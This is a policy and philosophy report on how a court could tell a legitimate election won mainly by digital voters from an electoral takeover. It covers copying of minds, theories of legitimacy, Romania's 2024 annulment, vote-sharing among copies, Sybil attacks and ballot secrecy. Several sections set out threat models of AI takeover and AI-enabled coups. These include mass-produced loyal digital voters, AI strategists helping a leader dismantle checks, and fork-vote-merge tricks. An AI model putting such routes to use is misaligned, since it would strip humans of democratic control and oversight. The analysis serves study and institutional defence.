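# How to tell a legitimate digital-majority election result from an electoral takeover of government

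## Digital voters, legitimacy and takeover: what has to be judged

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have moral status, which means its interests may count for their own sake. It could be an AI system or software that reproduces the workings of one person's brain. Experts disagree about whether computers can host conscious minds. If the law gave some digital minds the right to vote, they would become digital voters, and because software is easy to copy, they might soon outnumber human voters. A digital majority is an electorate in which digital voters outnumber humans, or an election that a party or candidate wins mainly on digital votes.

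A government elected by a digital majority might be legitimate, or it might be the product of an electoral takeover, in which someone gains control of government through elections but without the authority that a fair election gives. A legitimate win and a takeover can produce identical returns, with the same turnout and margin and no forged ballots. A court hearing a challenge to the result, or an official deciding whether to hand over power, would need some way to tell them apart.

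### How copying changes an electorate

Human electorates grow slowly, since a newborn in most countries must wait eighteen years to vote. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, contrast this with software, which anyone with the hardware can copy exactly and quickly. A copy of an adult mind is already an adult. Population changes that would take humans centuries could therefore happen in a fraction of a human lifetime, slowing only when hardware or some other resource ran short.

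Suppose one digital mind copies itself once a month and every copy does the same. After 26 months there are 2²⁶ of them, about 67 million, which is enough to outnumber a country's 50 million human voters. They all belong to one lineage, the set of digital minds copied, directly or through other copies, from a single original.

The hardware to run such numbers of digital voters may not be far off. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from a projection that the largest AI company will command about 10²³ calculations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If AI systems by then use computation as efficiently as brains do, that company could run between one million and ten billion human-equivalent minds. One million would be enough to swing an election in a small country, and ten billion is more than the number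 of people alive. Davidson and his co-authors think the upper end is more plausible.

It is also unclear how many voters a group of copies would count as. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. The same program can run in parallel, two copies can merge their memories, and a copy can lie dormant for months. Registrars of human voters have never had to decide whether two applicants are the same person because one is a copy of the other.

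Voter creation is any act that adds voters to the roll. Copying is one form. Granting citizenship and moving residents into a district are others, and politicians have used both to gain an advantage. Copying is faster and cheaper, and the person who wants the votes can also be the one who makes the voters.

### The problem as Shulman and Bostrom state it

Shulman and Bostrom start from principles that most democracies already profess: beings of equal moral status should have equal political standing, people may have as many children as they like, and the majority governs. If some digital minds have a moral status at least equal to that of humans and multiply freely, they become an enormous supermajority without anyone cheating. Democratic principles then entitle them to political control, including control over transfer payments and the system of property rights.

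Control over government transfers could decide whether humans survive. If AI systems take over most paid work, many humans may depend on something like a universal basic income. If a fast-growing digital population had an equal claim to that income, it would exhaust the budget, and an equal stipend would fall towards the cost of running a digital mind, which is likely to be far below what a human needs to live on. Giving the money to those who would benefit most would be no better for humans, since the amount that keeps one person alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

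To avoid this outcome, a society must either treat humans better than digital minds with equal status and greater need, or restrict copying in ways that would violate reproductive liberty if the state applied them to humans. Shulman and Bostrom think some compromises would serve both populations very well, such as one that gives humanity 0.01% of a vastly larger stock of resources. They think it is harder to find an arrangement that stops one side from trampling the other later.

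In a later list of tentative claims, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman hold that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the making of minds. This worry differs from the supermajority problem, which would arise even if every digital voter thought for itself. Mass-produced supporters are a problem because whoever ordered them in effect controls their votes. Losing to them is arguably different from losing an election to independent digital citizens, even though the vote totals may be exactly the same.

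### Law and opinion in late 2026

No AI system votes in public elections today. The Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, a research and policy group, describes AI systems as objects under the law, and US law does not recognise them as legal persons, meaning entities that can hold legal rights and duties. Legal personhood alone does not confer the right to vote. Corporations, for example, are legal persons that can own property and sign contracts, but they generally cannot vote. An AI system would therefore need legal personhood, or some substitute for it, and a separate grant of the right to vote.

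By September 2026, four US states had passed laws to block the first of those steps (Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026), and legislators had introduced similar bills in twelve states in all, according to *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary by Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola in AI Frontiers. The post *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a study of these bills, reports that many share nearly identical wording and that the bills met virtually no organised opposition. The sponsors' motives included religious belief, a wish to keep humans answerable for harm and, in the early bills, hostility to the idea of rights for rivers or forests.

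Under the Utah Code section *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" artificial intelligence. The same list includes bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The chapter defines legal personhood to include both the rights and obligations of an individual and those of a person other than an individual (Utah Code, 2024), so the ban covers corporate-style status as well as citizenship. Idaho's version, *Personhood Status* in the Idaho Code (2023), adds a clause protecting corporations and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022. Tennessee's law, which the bill tracker FastDemocracy records as Public Chapter 781 of April 2026, excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state code.

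Ohio's proposal would go further and declare AI systems non-sentient, but Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that the state looked unlikely to pass AI regulation before the end of 2026.

These laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no rights to lose. Alexander and Caviola argue that their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. They oppose blanket bans as premature, but suggest that a narrower ban on AI voting would better address the danger of a single company creating voters in bulk. The existing bans are ordinary statutes, so a later legislature can repeal them. If it did, and digital voters then won an election, the old ban would have no bearing on whether the new government had the right to rule.

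The nearest thing to evidence on whether the public would support such a repeal is a survey that Caviola and Saad (2025) report in *Futures with Digital Minds*. In February and March 2025, they surveyed 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. They asked respondents to suppose that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to picture public opinion ten years later. They defined a digital mind more narrowly than above, as a computer system capable of subjective experience.

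| What share of human citizens will believe that ... | Median forecast | Experts answering |
|---|---|---|
| digital minds exist | 60% | 51 |
| digital minds should have basic protection from harm | 50% | 50 |
| digital minds should also have civil rights, such as self-ownership | 30% | 50 |

Only one expert in ten expected a majority of citizens to favour civil rights. The forecasts varied widely, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take digital minds seriously, which may have pushed the figures up. The survey also used self-ownership as its example of a civil right and did not ask about voting. Support for a digital franchise could well be lower than 30%. If the experts are roughly right and a digital electorate appears within that first decade, a court, government or legislature will probably have created it ahead of public opinion, and many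 humans will dispute its first victory from the start.

### Legality, legitimacy and belief

Calling an election result legitimate can mean that it was lawful, that it gave the winner a right to rule, or that people accept it. Political philosophers reserve the word legitimacy for the right to rule. A result can meet one of these standards and fail another. South Africa's apartheid parliaments were lawfully elected, but the elections shut out the black majority, and few people now think those parliaments had a right to govern that majority. The framers of the US Constitution let it take effect with the consent of nine states, although the Articles of Confederation, then in force, required all thirteen to agree to any change. Hardly anyone concludes from this that American government has lacked authority ever since.

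When most voters are digital, their belief that a government is rightful is almost worthless as evidence that it has a right to rule. Anyone who can mass-produce minds that back a candidate can also make those minds sincerely believe that the candidate's victory is rightful. A poll showing that 90% of the electorate accepts the result would then add no independent evidence. Belief in a government's rightfulness may still be what matters for predicting whether it will last, and the sociologist Max Weber classified regimes by the kind of belief that sustained them.

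Whoever judges the result needs an account of what gives a government the right to rule, and philosophers offer competing ones. On the procedural view, a government has authority because the method that chose it gave everyone a fair and equal say. Thomas Christiano, a prominent defender of this view, argues that because people disagree about justice and each is prone to bias, the way to treat them publicly as equals is to give each an equal share in the decision. If digital voters are among those equals, their victory binds the humans who voted against it, just as a human majority's victory would. But humans could still object on this view if someone had created a million obedient voters, because that person would have far more than an equal say. Christiano also accepts that democratic authority weakens where there is a persistent minority, a group that loses nearly every vote, and humans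 could easily become one.

Richard Arneson defends the view that democracy has authority only if it governs better than the alternatives would. On this view, how the voters came to exist matters only insofar as it affects the quality of government. This test is hard to apply the day after an election, when the new government has no record. It also raises the question of whose good counts. Shulman and Bostrom describe possible digital minds that turn resources into well-being more efficiently than humans can. They note that a simple utilitarian, who wants the largest total of well-being, would have to give such minds everything and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. Arneson's view does not require maximizing total well-being, but a judge who relied on outcomes alone would have to explain what rules that out.

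Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of the non-domination view, asks whether anyone lives at another's mercy. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the master can stop being kind at any time. On this view, humans have a grievance if a digital majority could strip them of property or protection at will, even if it never does. A constitution that really restrained the majority would answer that grievance. But digital minds with no vote and no rights would also live at the mercy of humans, so keeping them off the electoral roll would replace one possible domination with another.

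These theories can lead to different verdicts on the same election. If a benevolent party won a landslide with the votes of independent digital citizens in a country with weak courts, the result might satisfy Christiano and Arneson but still trouble Pettit. Someone who hasn't decided which of them is right can at least identify the facts each verdict would depend on.

### Takeover and loss of power

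Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "AI takeover" for cases in which AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. He distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build flourishing lives, for instance because they can no longer obtain food and shelter. Disenfranchisement means that humans as a species lose influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Humans could all keep their votes and still be disenfranchised in this sense, because their votes no longer changed anything.

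Power over others is not always objectionable. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for their benefit. The coach has power over the team without disempowering it. Domination therefore requires illegitimate power. Bales mostly stays neutral on what makes power illegitimate, suggesting only that it matters whether the holder can act against people's interests or ignore them. His definitions help to describe what humans might lose, but a judge can't use them to decide whether a digital government dominates anyone without first knowing whether that government is legitimate.

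Davidson and his co-authors write about human takeovers, in which a small group, perhaps one person, uses advanced AI to seize control of a state. They call this "wholly illegitimate". The group might be company executives, generals or a head of state. In an electoral takeover, digital voters might conspire on their own, or they might be used by a human who never appears on the ballot.

Humans can lose power without any takeover. Bales mentions a world that AI has made so complex that people can no longer understand it or meaningfully shape events. Humans could also lose power through honest elections. If digital citizens who arrived by fair and open rules, and who think for themselves, outvote humans for a generation, then humanity has lost much of its influence over civilisation, but that doesn't settle whether anyone has wronged it.

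A takeover need not break the law either. Davidson and his co-authors discuss backsliding, in which a head of state works within the political system to remove the checks on his own power. In one of their scenarios, a head of state gains exclusive personal access to AI systems with superhuman skill in political strategy. They help his party win landslide elections while he takes selective legal action against opponents, invokes emergency powers and finally dissolves the legislature. The scenario includes crimes, such as a cyberattack staged to look like a foreign one, but the landslide victories could be legal. A takeover would be quicker still in a country that gave digital minds the vote and set no limit on copying them, because a company could lawfully register enough voters to choose the government.

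A footnote in *AI-Enabled Coups* lists possible paths to a coup that the main analysis leaves out. In one, a company outgrows the state, buying up most of the country's resources until it is effectively the government. The company might never "break the law, or even take illegitimate actions". If this is still a coup, it is one because so much power ends up in so few hands. If coups are wrong because of how people carry them out, it is hard to see why this one belongs on the list. Electoral takeover, as defined above, depends on whether the winner has the authority that a fair election gives, and so mainly on how the power was won. Anyone who cares more about how concentrated power becomes will give greater weight to whether the losers can ever win it back.

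### The same-rule check and the tests

Philosophers and election lawyers have no agreed list of tests for a digital majority. The tests below come from democratic theory and the law of human elections, and each needs adapting to voters that can be copied. The risk in adapting them is that a human judge who dislikes the result can devise a requirement that digital voters will fail.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any proposed restriction on digital minds by whether people would accept it for humans with the same powers. This report calls that safeguard the same-rule check. A restriction that passes may also be acceptable for digital minds. They imagine humans who could produce a baby every few minutes by putting garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would surely limit reproduction, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond for each child's upkeep or by issuing permits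 under a quota. If humans could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones", for instance by making an original share its vote with its copies.

To apply the check, we restate the rule without the words "human" and "digital", naming the power or fact that is supposed to justify it. We then imagine humans with that feature and ask whether the rule still looks fair. "No AI system may vote" is hard to restate this way. "Nobody may vote in an election called after they were created by a candidate" easily passes. It is less clear whether an eighteen-year waiting period passes. Human children wait because they are immature, and a human who somehow reached full maturity in a day could fairly object to waiting the rest of the eighteen years.

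The check is limited because it relies on intuitions about people who do not exist, and it can show that a rule is permissible but not that a country should adopt it. Digital minds may also have traits that no imagined human shares. Bostrom and Shulman point out that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. For example, copies made through illegal mass replication might face limits on their political power even though each has the same moral status as a mind made lawfully.

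The tests below aim to be neutral, meaning that they never mention whether a voter is human or digital. A judge would begin with the procedure, which covers the rules, the voter roll and the count, since courts already know how to examine those. The judge would then ask who created the voters, because one company could have made most of the electorate even if the procedure was faultless. Many separate creators might all have built in loyalty to the same party, so the judge must also ask whether the voters' preferences are their own. Even voters with their own preferences may all vote the same way if they are near-identical copies, so the judge has to measure how independently they voted. Finally, the judge must ask whether the result can be undone, because a winner who passed every earlier test might still use the victory to ensure they never lose again.

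## Checking the rules, the voter roll and the count

A court hearing an election challenge starts by asking whether the authorities followed the election law, whether everyone on the roll had a right to be there, and whether officials counted the votes honestly. Courts have answered these questions many times before, and a judge can ask them without settling what makes a government legitimate or what kind of mind cast each ballot.

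Four international texts describe a sound procedure. Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, gives every citizen the right to vote at genuine periodic elections, by universal and equal suffrage and by secret ballot. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 25* (1996) explains what this requires of governments. In the CSCE's *Document of the Copenhagen Meeting of the Conference on the Human Dimension* (1990), thirty-five governments from Europe and North America declared that the freely expressed will of the people is "the basis of the authority and legitimacy of all government". The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, published its *Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters* in 2002. Only the covenant is binding, but courts and election observers draw on all four.

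| What to check | Standard | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Election law | No change to its fundamental elements in the year before the vote | Code of Good Practice |
| Right to vote | All adult citizens have it, subject only to reasonable limits such as a minimum age; no property, literacy or education tests | Covenant; UN Human Rights Committee; CSCE |
| Voter roll | Permanent, public, open to correction, and brought up to date at least once a year | Code of Good Practice |
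| Weight of votes | One person, one vote, with every elector's vote equal | UN Human Rights Committee |
| Campaign | Voters form opinions free of violence, inducement and manipulative interference, and without fear of retribution | UN Human Rights Committee; CSCE |
| Ballot | Secret, and voters cannot waive the secrecy | UN Human Rights Committee |
| Count | Honest, in front of candidates or their agents, with public results and independent scrutiny | UN Human Rights Committee; CSCE |
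| Appeal | A court can annul the result where irregularities may have affected it | Code of Good Practice |

The one-year rule is meant to stop governments from rewriting election law after they have seen the polls. The Code's examples of fundamental elements are the electoral system itself, the membership of electoral commissions and constituency boundaries. The right to vote is not among them, but the list is open-ended. A law that gave millions of digital minds the vote three months before an election would matter more than almost any redrawn boundary. The legislature might argue that it was ending an unjust exclusion. This argument has some merit, because the Commission accepted in 2005 that nobody should use the one-year rule to preserve an arrangement that itself breaches European electoral standards.

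The rule restricts changes to the law but doesn't limit how fast the electorate can grow under existing law. If a country gave digital minds the vote five years ago, a company could add ten million voters in the last week of the campaign without any change to the law.

These texts refer to citizens and were written with humans in mind. But they mostly set a minimum, and a state may let more people vote than they require. Some states let permanent residents vote in local elections, and the Human Rights Committee only asks governments to report it. So a law giving digital minds the vote would not, on its face, breach the checklist. If those minds were also citizens, they could argue that the Committee's ban on distinctions by "birth or other status" protects them too. A human government that removed them from the roll and then won the election might itself fail the checklist.

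### When courts annul an election

The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) treats annulling an election as a last resort because it overrules the voters. The central condition, which comes from the Commission's Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters, is that the irregularities must be serious enough that they may have affected the outcome. Election lawyers call this materiality.

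Courts differ over how likely it must be that irregularities affected the result. According to the Commission, Norway and Romania require that they more likely than not did, while Estonia, Mexico, Serbia and South Korea require only that they could have. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court requires a concrete possibility that is not entirely remote. Austria's court is the most willing to annul, because it requires only that officials broke a rule designed to prevent manipulation and that the breach could have influenced the result, without proof that any manipulation took place.

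Austria's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential runoff of May 2016 after officials mishandled postal votes and passed early results to selected journalists. The court found no evidence of deliberate fraud, but the irregularities affected about 78,000 ballots and the winning margin was about 31,000. Alexander Van der Bellen, who had won in May, won again in December. In Ukraine in 2004, the Supreme Court found widespread fraud in a runoff that officials had awarded to Viktor Yanukovych, and Viktor Yushchenko won the rerun.

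The Commission thinks the threshold for annulment should be high everywhere, but that requiring proof of an actual effect would be too demanding. A court may add up many small irregularities. If a partial rerun would be fair, it should annul the result only in the districts they affected. Before annulling, it should also be satisfied that this will do less harm than letting the flawed result stand.

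It is harder to judge whether ineligible votes changed the result when the voters are copies. Suppose a court finds that 40,000 ineligible voters cast ballots in an election won by 30,000 votes. If they are a mixed group of humans who split 55 to 45 for the winner, removing their votes cuts the margin by only 4,000, and the result stands. If they are copies that all voted for the winner, removing their votes cuts the margin by 40,000, and someone else wins. Because the ballot is secret, the court cannot look up how they voted. Checking only whether the ineligible votes outnumber the margin gives the same answer in both cases, so a court that wants to know what probably happened would need evidence of how alike the copies are.

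### Romania's annulled presidential election

Romania's 2024 presidential election is the most important recent case of a court annulling a vote because of what happened in the campaign, although nobody had shown that the count was wrong. Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, came first in the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. He had averaged just 5% in the polls, according to OSW (2024), a Warsaw research centre. He was due to face Elena Lasconi, the leader of a centre-right party, in a runoff on 8 December.

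On 27 November two other candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the first round, alleging that rivals had broken campaign finance rules and deceived voters. The court ordered a recount of every ballot and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the intelligence agencies. On 6 December the Constitutional Court of Romania (2024) unanimously annulled "the entire electoral process" and ordered it to start again. The court acted on its own initiative, under a clause of the constitution that makes it responsible for ensuring that presidential elections follow the proper procedure.

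The declassified notes described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. They said that about 25,000 accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and that one user had paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. He had declared no campaign spending. The agencies also counted more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems and pointed to similarities with Russian operations in other countries. The notes did not show that anyone had altered a vote. The court based its decision on hidden financing and the non-transparent use of digital technology and AI. It held that these had manipulated voters and denied the candidates an equal chance.

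By then Romanians abroad had begun voting in the runoff. The Central Electoral Bureau ordered an end to voting at home and abroad, according to a court ruling in the ElectionJudgments database. Iohannis, whose term was to expire on 21 December, stayed in office. Lasconi, who had lost her place in the runoff along with Georgescu, accused the court of "trampling on democracy". Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), a legal commentary published the next day, called the decision extreme and deeply concerning. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference. Later in December 2024, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced one of the suspicious TikTok campaigns to a contract that the National Liberal Party, then in government,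 had paid for.

In its January 2025 report, requested by the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, the Venice Commission declined to rule on the Romanian facts, but several of its principles are hard to reconcile with the court's annulment of the election. A court that acts on its own initiative should have a clear legal basis, hear the candidates affected and itself show why the irregularities may have changed the outcome. It may use classified intelligence as context but must not rest its decision on that alone, because outsiders cannot check it. The Commission also found it hard to see how the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulment, or how success on social media could by itself prove a breach of the rules. Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* judged that the court had breached most of these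 principles.

The report also partly supported the court. The Commission accepted that gross violations of campaign finance rules can justify annulling an election, and that foreign interference can do as much damage as interference by a candidate. If no court could annul an election on such grounds, the rules would have little force.

The annulment did not bar Georgescu from the rerun (Pieńkowski 2024, *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*). But in March 2025 the electoral bureau rejected his new candidacy, and the Constitutional Court upheld that decision. The European Court of Human Rights also turned him down; it has never applied the European convention's right to free elections to a presidential vote. George Simion, another nationalist, led the first round of the rerun on 4 May, but Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won the runoff two weeks later with about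 54%. Simion asked the Constitutional Court to annul the result, and it refused.

A judge who suspects that someone has manufactured a digital majority may be tempted to act as the Romanian court did when faced with an alarming winner, a secret intelligence file and very little time. The Commission's standards of evidence would apply just as well, but the remedy would be harder to apply. A rerun could give Romanians a better-regulated campaign, but if the manufactured voters were still on the roll, they would elect the same winner, perhaps by a larger margin if the copying had continued. The court would have to decide who belonged on the roll before ordering a new vote.

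### Counting minds that fork and merge

Human voters are easy to count because each has one body, which can only be in one place at a time. In *Artificial Persons* (2026), the philosophers Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar examine what happens when this doesn't hold. They start from John Rawls's view that a person, for political purposes, is anyone with a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life. They argue that an AI system could have both without being able to feel anything. They don't think any current system qualifies, but they think one that did would be entitled to full political rights.

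Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons a digital mind would be if it could fork, merge and restore itself from a saved copy. They also leave open how many votes it should have in a fair election, which a registrar would have to decide.

Suppose the law gives a vote to every mind running on polling day. One mind could fork into 1,000 on Monday, cast 1,000 votes on Tuesday and merge back into one on Wednesday, using two days of computing. A registration deadline would make this slower and more expensive but wouldn't prevent it. Updating the voter roll once a year is enough for humans, but it would miss most of the change among digital voters, because a lineage that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year.

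If two citizens with separate lives merge into one mind, it seems natural to give that mind one vote, since one person is now making the choice. Citizens who cared about their votes would then put off merging until the polls had closed.

Restoring a mind from backup seems easier, because a person who loses six months of memories keeps their vote. The registrar would still need an independent record of who had voted, because a mind restored from a backup made the day before it voted would believe that it hadn't. If the supposedly lost original turned out to be still running on another machine, the two minds would have equally good claims to a single registration.

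Stored copies could be even cheaper. A company might keep a million of them switched off and run them for a few minutes every four years. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar offer a reason not to count such copies. On their reading of Rawls, a person exercises the capacities that make them a person over a whole life, and they doubt that something running for only a few minutes could have those capacities. That would justify requiring voters to have run for some minimum period. The same-rule check supports this requirement less clearly, since a human who spent most of the past four years in a coma does not usually lose the vote.

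### Sharing one vote among copies

Giving each lineage one vote in total avoids having to decide how many persons it contains. Shulman and Bostrom mentioned this possibility for humans who could duplicate themselves. If a lineage has *n* members, including the original, each holds 1/*n* of a vote, so each member of a lineage of 1,000 holds 0.001 of a vote. A party therefore gains no voting weight by making a million copies of a loyal member.

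The rule works well on the day of copying but less well each year after. After twenty years of different jobs and friends, the 1,000 copies may disagree about politics and have no more in common than former classmates, yet each would still have a thousandth of a neighbour's vote. Identical twins begin as one embryo, but no country makes them share a vote. If humans could copy themselves as adults, we might well accept shared votes for the first year, but we would probably object after twenty. The Human Rights Committee's standard is that one elector's vote should equal another's. That allows copies to share a vote only if the whole lineage counts as a single elector, which is no longer believable after twenty years.

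Equal shares would also let one copy weaken another. Suppose an original makes a single copy, so that each holds half a vote. If the copy then makes 998 more, the original's share falls from 0.5 to 0.001, though it made none of them. The law could instead require each mind to divide only its own share with the copies it makes. The original would then keep its half vote, and the other 999 would split the remaining half, getting about 0.0005 each. This protects the original, but each of the others would have roughly a thousandth of its voting weight only because they were created later.

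Vote-sharing also doesn't stop a company from gaining votes by creating new minds. The company could train 1,000 minds separately, and each would start its own lineage with a full vote. With less work, it might be able to copy one mind, retrain each copy slightly and register the results as new. The law would have to define how much retraining makes a new mind, and companies would do just enough to qualify. A broader definition that put every mind built from the same base model in one lineage would prevent this, but it could leave almost no digital minds with a meaningful vote. If all the digital minds in a country came from five base models, they would have five votes between them, however different their lives had been.

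A waiting period deals with some of these cases. The table compares three possible rules by the number of votes each would allow.

| Case | Every running mind votes | One vote per lineage | Only minds that have lived separately for five years vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long-registered mind makes 999 copies a week before polling | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| The same 1,000 minds have lived apart for ten years | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
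| A company trains 1,000 unrelated minds a week before polling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A company trains 1,000 unrelated minds six years before polling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The five-year rule gives the most sensible results in the first three cases, but a patient company can get round it by planning one or two elections ahead. The rule also excludes newly made minds that think entirely for themselves. A law could combine the rules, for instance by letting each copy's share grow from 1/*n* to a full vote over several years, but a company could still defeat it by waiting.

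### Fake identities and proof of personhood

A registrar must also make sure that one mind is not posing as many. John Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, studied this problem for computer networks in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He asked how a computer that receives only messages from others could determine whether two names belonged to two separate machines.

A system could check whether two names belong to separate machines by setting each name a puzzle that takes a certain amount of computing power and demanding the answers at the same time. A machine with barely enough power for one puzzle could not pass as two. But the number of identities a machine can fake grows in proportion to its power, so a data centre with 10,000 times that power could pass as 10,000. If the puzzles don't all arrive at the same time, even a modest machine can solve them one after another and pass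 as any number. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much either. If a newcomer needs three vouchers, an attacker with three accepted false identities can use them to admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that, outside unrealistic conditions, only a central authority that certifies identities can rule out such attacks.

An election office is a central authority that can certify voters, but it first needs a way to tell applicants apart. For humans it can use birth records, faces and fingerprints. Proof-of-personhood schemes do something similar online by giving each human one credential, without necessarily revealing who they are. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, scans people's irises. The computer scientist Bryan Ford proposed "pseudonym parties", at which everyone in a region gathers at the same hour and each person leaves with one token. Both methods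 depend on the human body, since people have their own irises and can attend only one gathering at a time.

Such schemes could keep AI systems from voting under human names, which would be useful in any election with separate rules for human and digital voters. They could not count digital voters, who have no irises and can attend every party at once. A law requiring an iris scan to vote would not be neutral, because it would exclude all digital minds by design.

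For digital voters, the nearest equivalent is remote attestation, in which a secure chip signs a statement about the program it is running. With trustworthy chips and an inventory of them, an election office could confirm which program was running on a given machine at a given time. If developers also had to log every copy, the office could trace which program each copy came from. It could not find an unlogged copy running on a machine missing from the inventory until that copy tried to register to vote. A chip also could not certify whether two running programs were one person or two.

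Even a perfect scheme would detect only false identities. If one mind pretends to be 1,000 voters, 999 of them don't exist, and the registrar can remove them from the roll. If it has made 999 copies of itself, there may be 1,000 minds, each able to pass any test of separate existence. Methods that expose false identities therefore offer little help against real copies, though computing power limits anyone who makes them, as it limited Douceur's attacker.

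### Secrecy for voters whose minds can be read

The secret ballot makes it harder to coerce voters or buy their votes. A landlord can't punish tenants for their votes without knowing how they voted, and a buyer has little reason to pay for a vote the seller can't prove they cast. The Human Rights Committee therefore requires states to protect voters from having to disclose how they voted or intend to vote. It also holds that voters cannot waive this protection, because if some could prove their choice, others would come under pressure to do the same.

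A curtain around the polling booth is enough to keep a human's vote secret because nobody can yet read a vote from a human brain. A digital mind runs on hardware that somebody owns, and the owner may be able to search its memory for the vote. The owner may also be able to punish the mind for its vote by pausing or deleting it, which is much worse than a landlord's retribution against a tenant. A digital voter could also sell its vote by letting the buyer read its memory to confirm how it voted.

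Engineers could make this harder. Some chips already keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs, so that the machine's owner can't read it. A voter could also erase its memory of voting, though some might resent having to forget. But anyone with a recent backup of the voter could start it on another machine, show it the ballot and see what it chose. Running it several times would show how firm the choice was. They could do this before polling day, while there was still time to replace voters who were going to choose a candidate they opposed. To prevent this, the law would have to forbid running a copy of a voter to learn its vote. The copies would need protection too, since each would be a mind under interrogation.

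Copying also weakens ballot secrecy. If one member of a recently copied lineage announces how it voted, anyone can guess how the others voted. An official count would reveal much the same thing if it reported results for a district that contained only one lineage. Election offices already merge the results of very small polling stations to protect human voters, and they could combine the results of different lineages in the same way.

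Secrecy may also hinder the judge. To find out whether someone had implanted a party loyalty, an examiner might want to inspect the voters' minds, which could also reveal their votes. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object to tests of sentience on the grounds that a liberal state should not assess its citizens' inner lives. The same objection would apply to routine searches for improper political opinions. An independent examiner could perhaps study a sample of voters outside the election period, with no access to their ballots and no power to report individual views to the government or to the machines' owners. This would limit the breach of secrecy but not remove it, because the examiner could still learn enough to predict a vote.

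Digital voters would presumably vote electronically, which could make the count harder for humans to check. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the voting machines used in the 2005 federal election, holding that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge. Cryptographic systems can let each voter confirm that the total includes their ballot without revealing their choice, but most humans would have to trust experts about how those systems work. If those experts were also digital, human losers would have good reason to want a simpler check, such as paper records they could count by hand.

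### An electorate that passes every check

Suppose a country has 50 million human voters. Three years before the next election, well outside the one-year limit, its legislature gives the vote to any digital mind that passes a citizenship exam. Over those three years, a company trains 60 million minds. It makes no copies, so each mind has its own lineage and a full vote. They all pass the exam, and each runs continuously on its own registered chip. The election office publishes the roll, which contains no false identities. The company never looks at a ballot or threatens a voter. Foreign observers watch the count, which has no errors, and the company's preferred party wins by 60 million votes to 50 million.

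On this evidence, the election passes every check on the list. The losing party can show that the company's 60 million voters decided the election, but a court can't annul the result for that reason alone. It must first find an irregularity whose effect it can measure, and there is none here. The losers would have a stronger case if the company had spent an undeclared million on advertising.

The Venice Commission leaves the losers one ground for challenge. A constitutional court with the power to review election law may annul an election because the law itself failed to guarantee free elections, even if everyone obeyed it. The losers could argue that a law allowing one company to supply most of the electorate fails in this way. To agree, the court would need a principle about who may add voters and how many. None of the four texts contains one, because nobody could manufacture an electorate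 when they were written. A judge who relied on the checklist alone would have to let the new government take office.

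## Finding out who created the voters

The company in that last example broke no rule, and every ballot was valid. The losers object that one firm decided how many supporters its party would have. Bostrom and Shulman would change either one-person-one-vote or the rules on making minds because this could happen. Their worry applies when a creator can both add enough voters to cover the margin and predict how they will vote. A firm that made 60 million minds without knowing their politics would enlarge the electorate without controlling it. If a party signed up forty devoted members, their votes would be predictable, but there would be far too few to cover the margin.

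The company's voters make up 55% of the 110 million who voted. If they reliably vote together, the other 50 million can never change a result, however they vote. Every ballot still counts equally, but Christiano's reason for obeying the outcome no longer applies, because the losers had no real share in the decision. A human majority of 55% can also outvote everyone else for years, but its members can fall out, and the other side can win some of them over. A creator who loses a few million supporters can make replacements.

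A candidate who wins a million votes by campaigning needs the agreement of a million people, any of whom could refuse, while someone who creates the voters needs nobody's agreement. After East Germany crushed a workers' uprising in 1953, Bertolt Brecht wrote a poem asking whether the government might find it easier to dissolve the people and elect another. Anyone who could create voters could come close to doing that.

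A firm that can create voters might gain political influence without creating any. If every party knows that the firm can add 20 million voters before the next election, each has a reason to give it what it wants. Rival parties could also order voters of their own, and elections would then go to whichever side could pay for more hardware.

### Four human precedents

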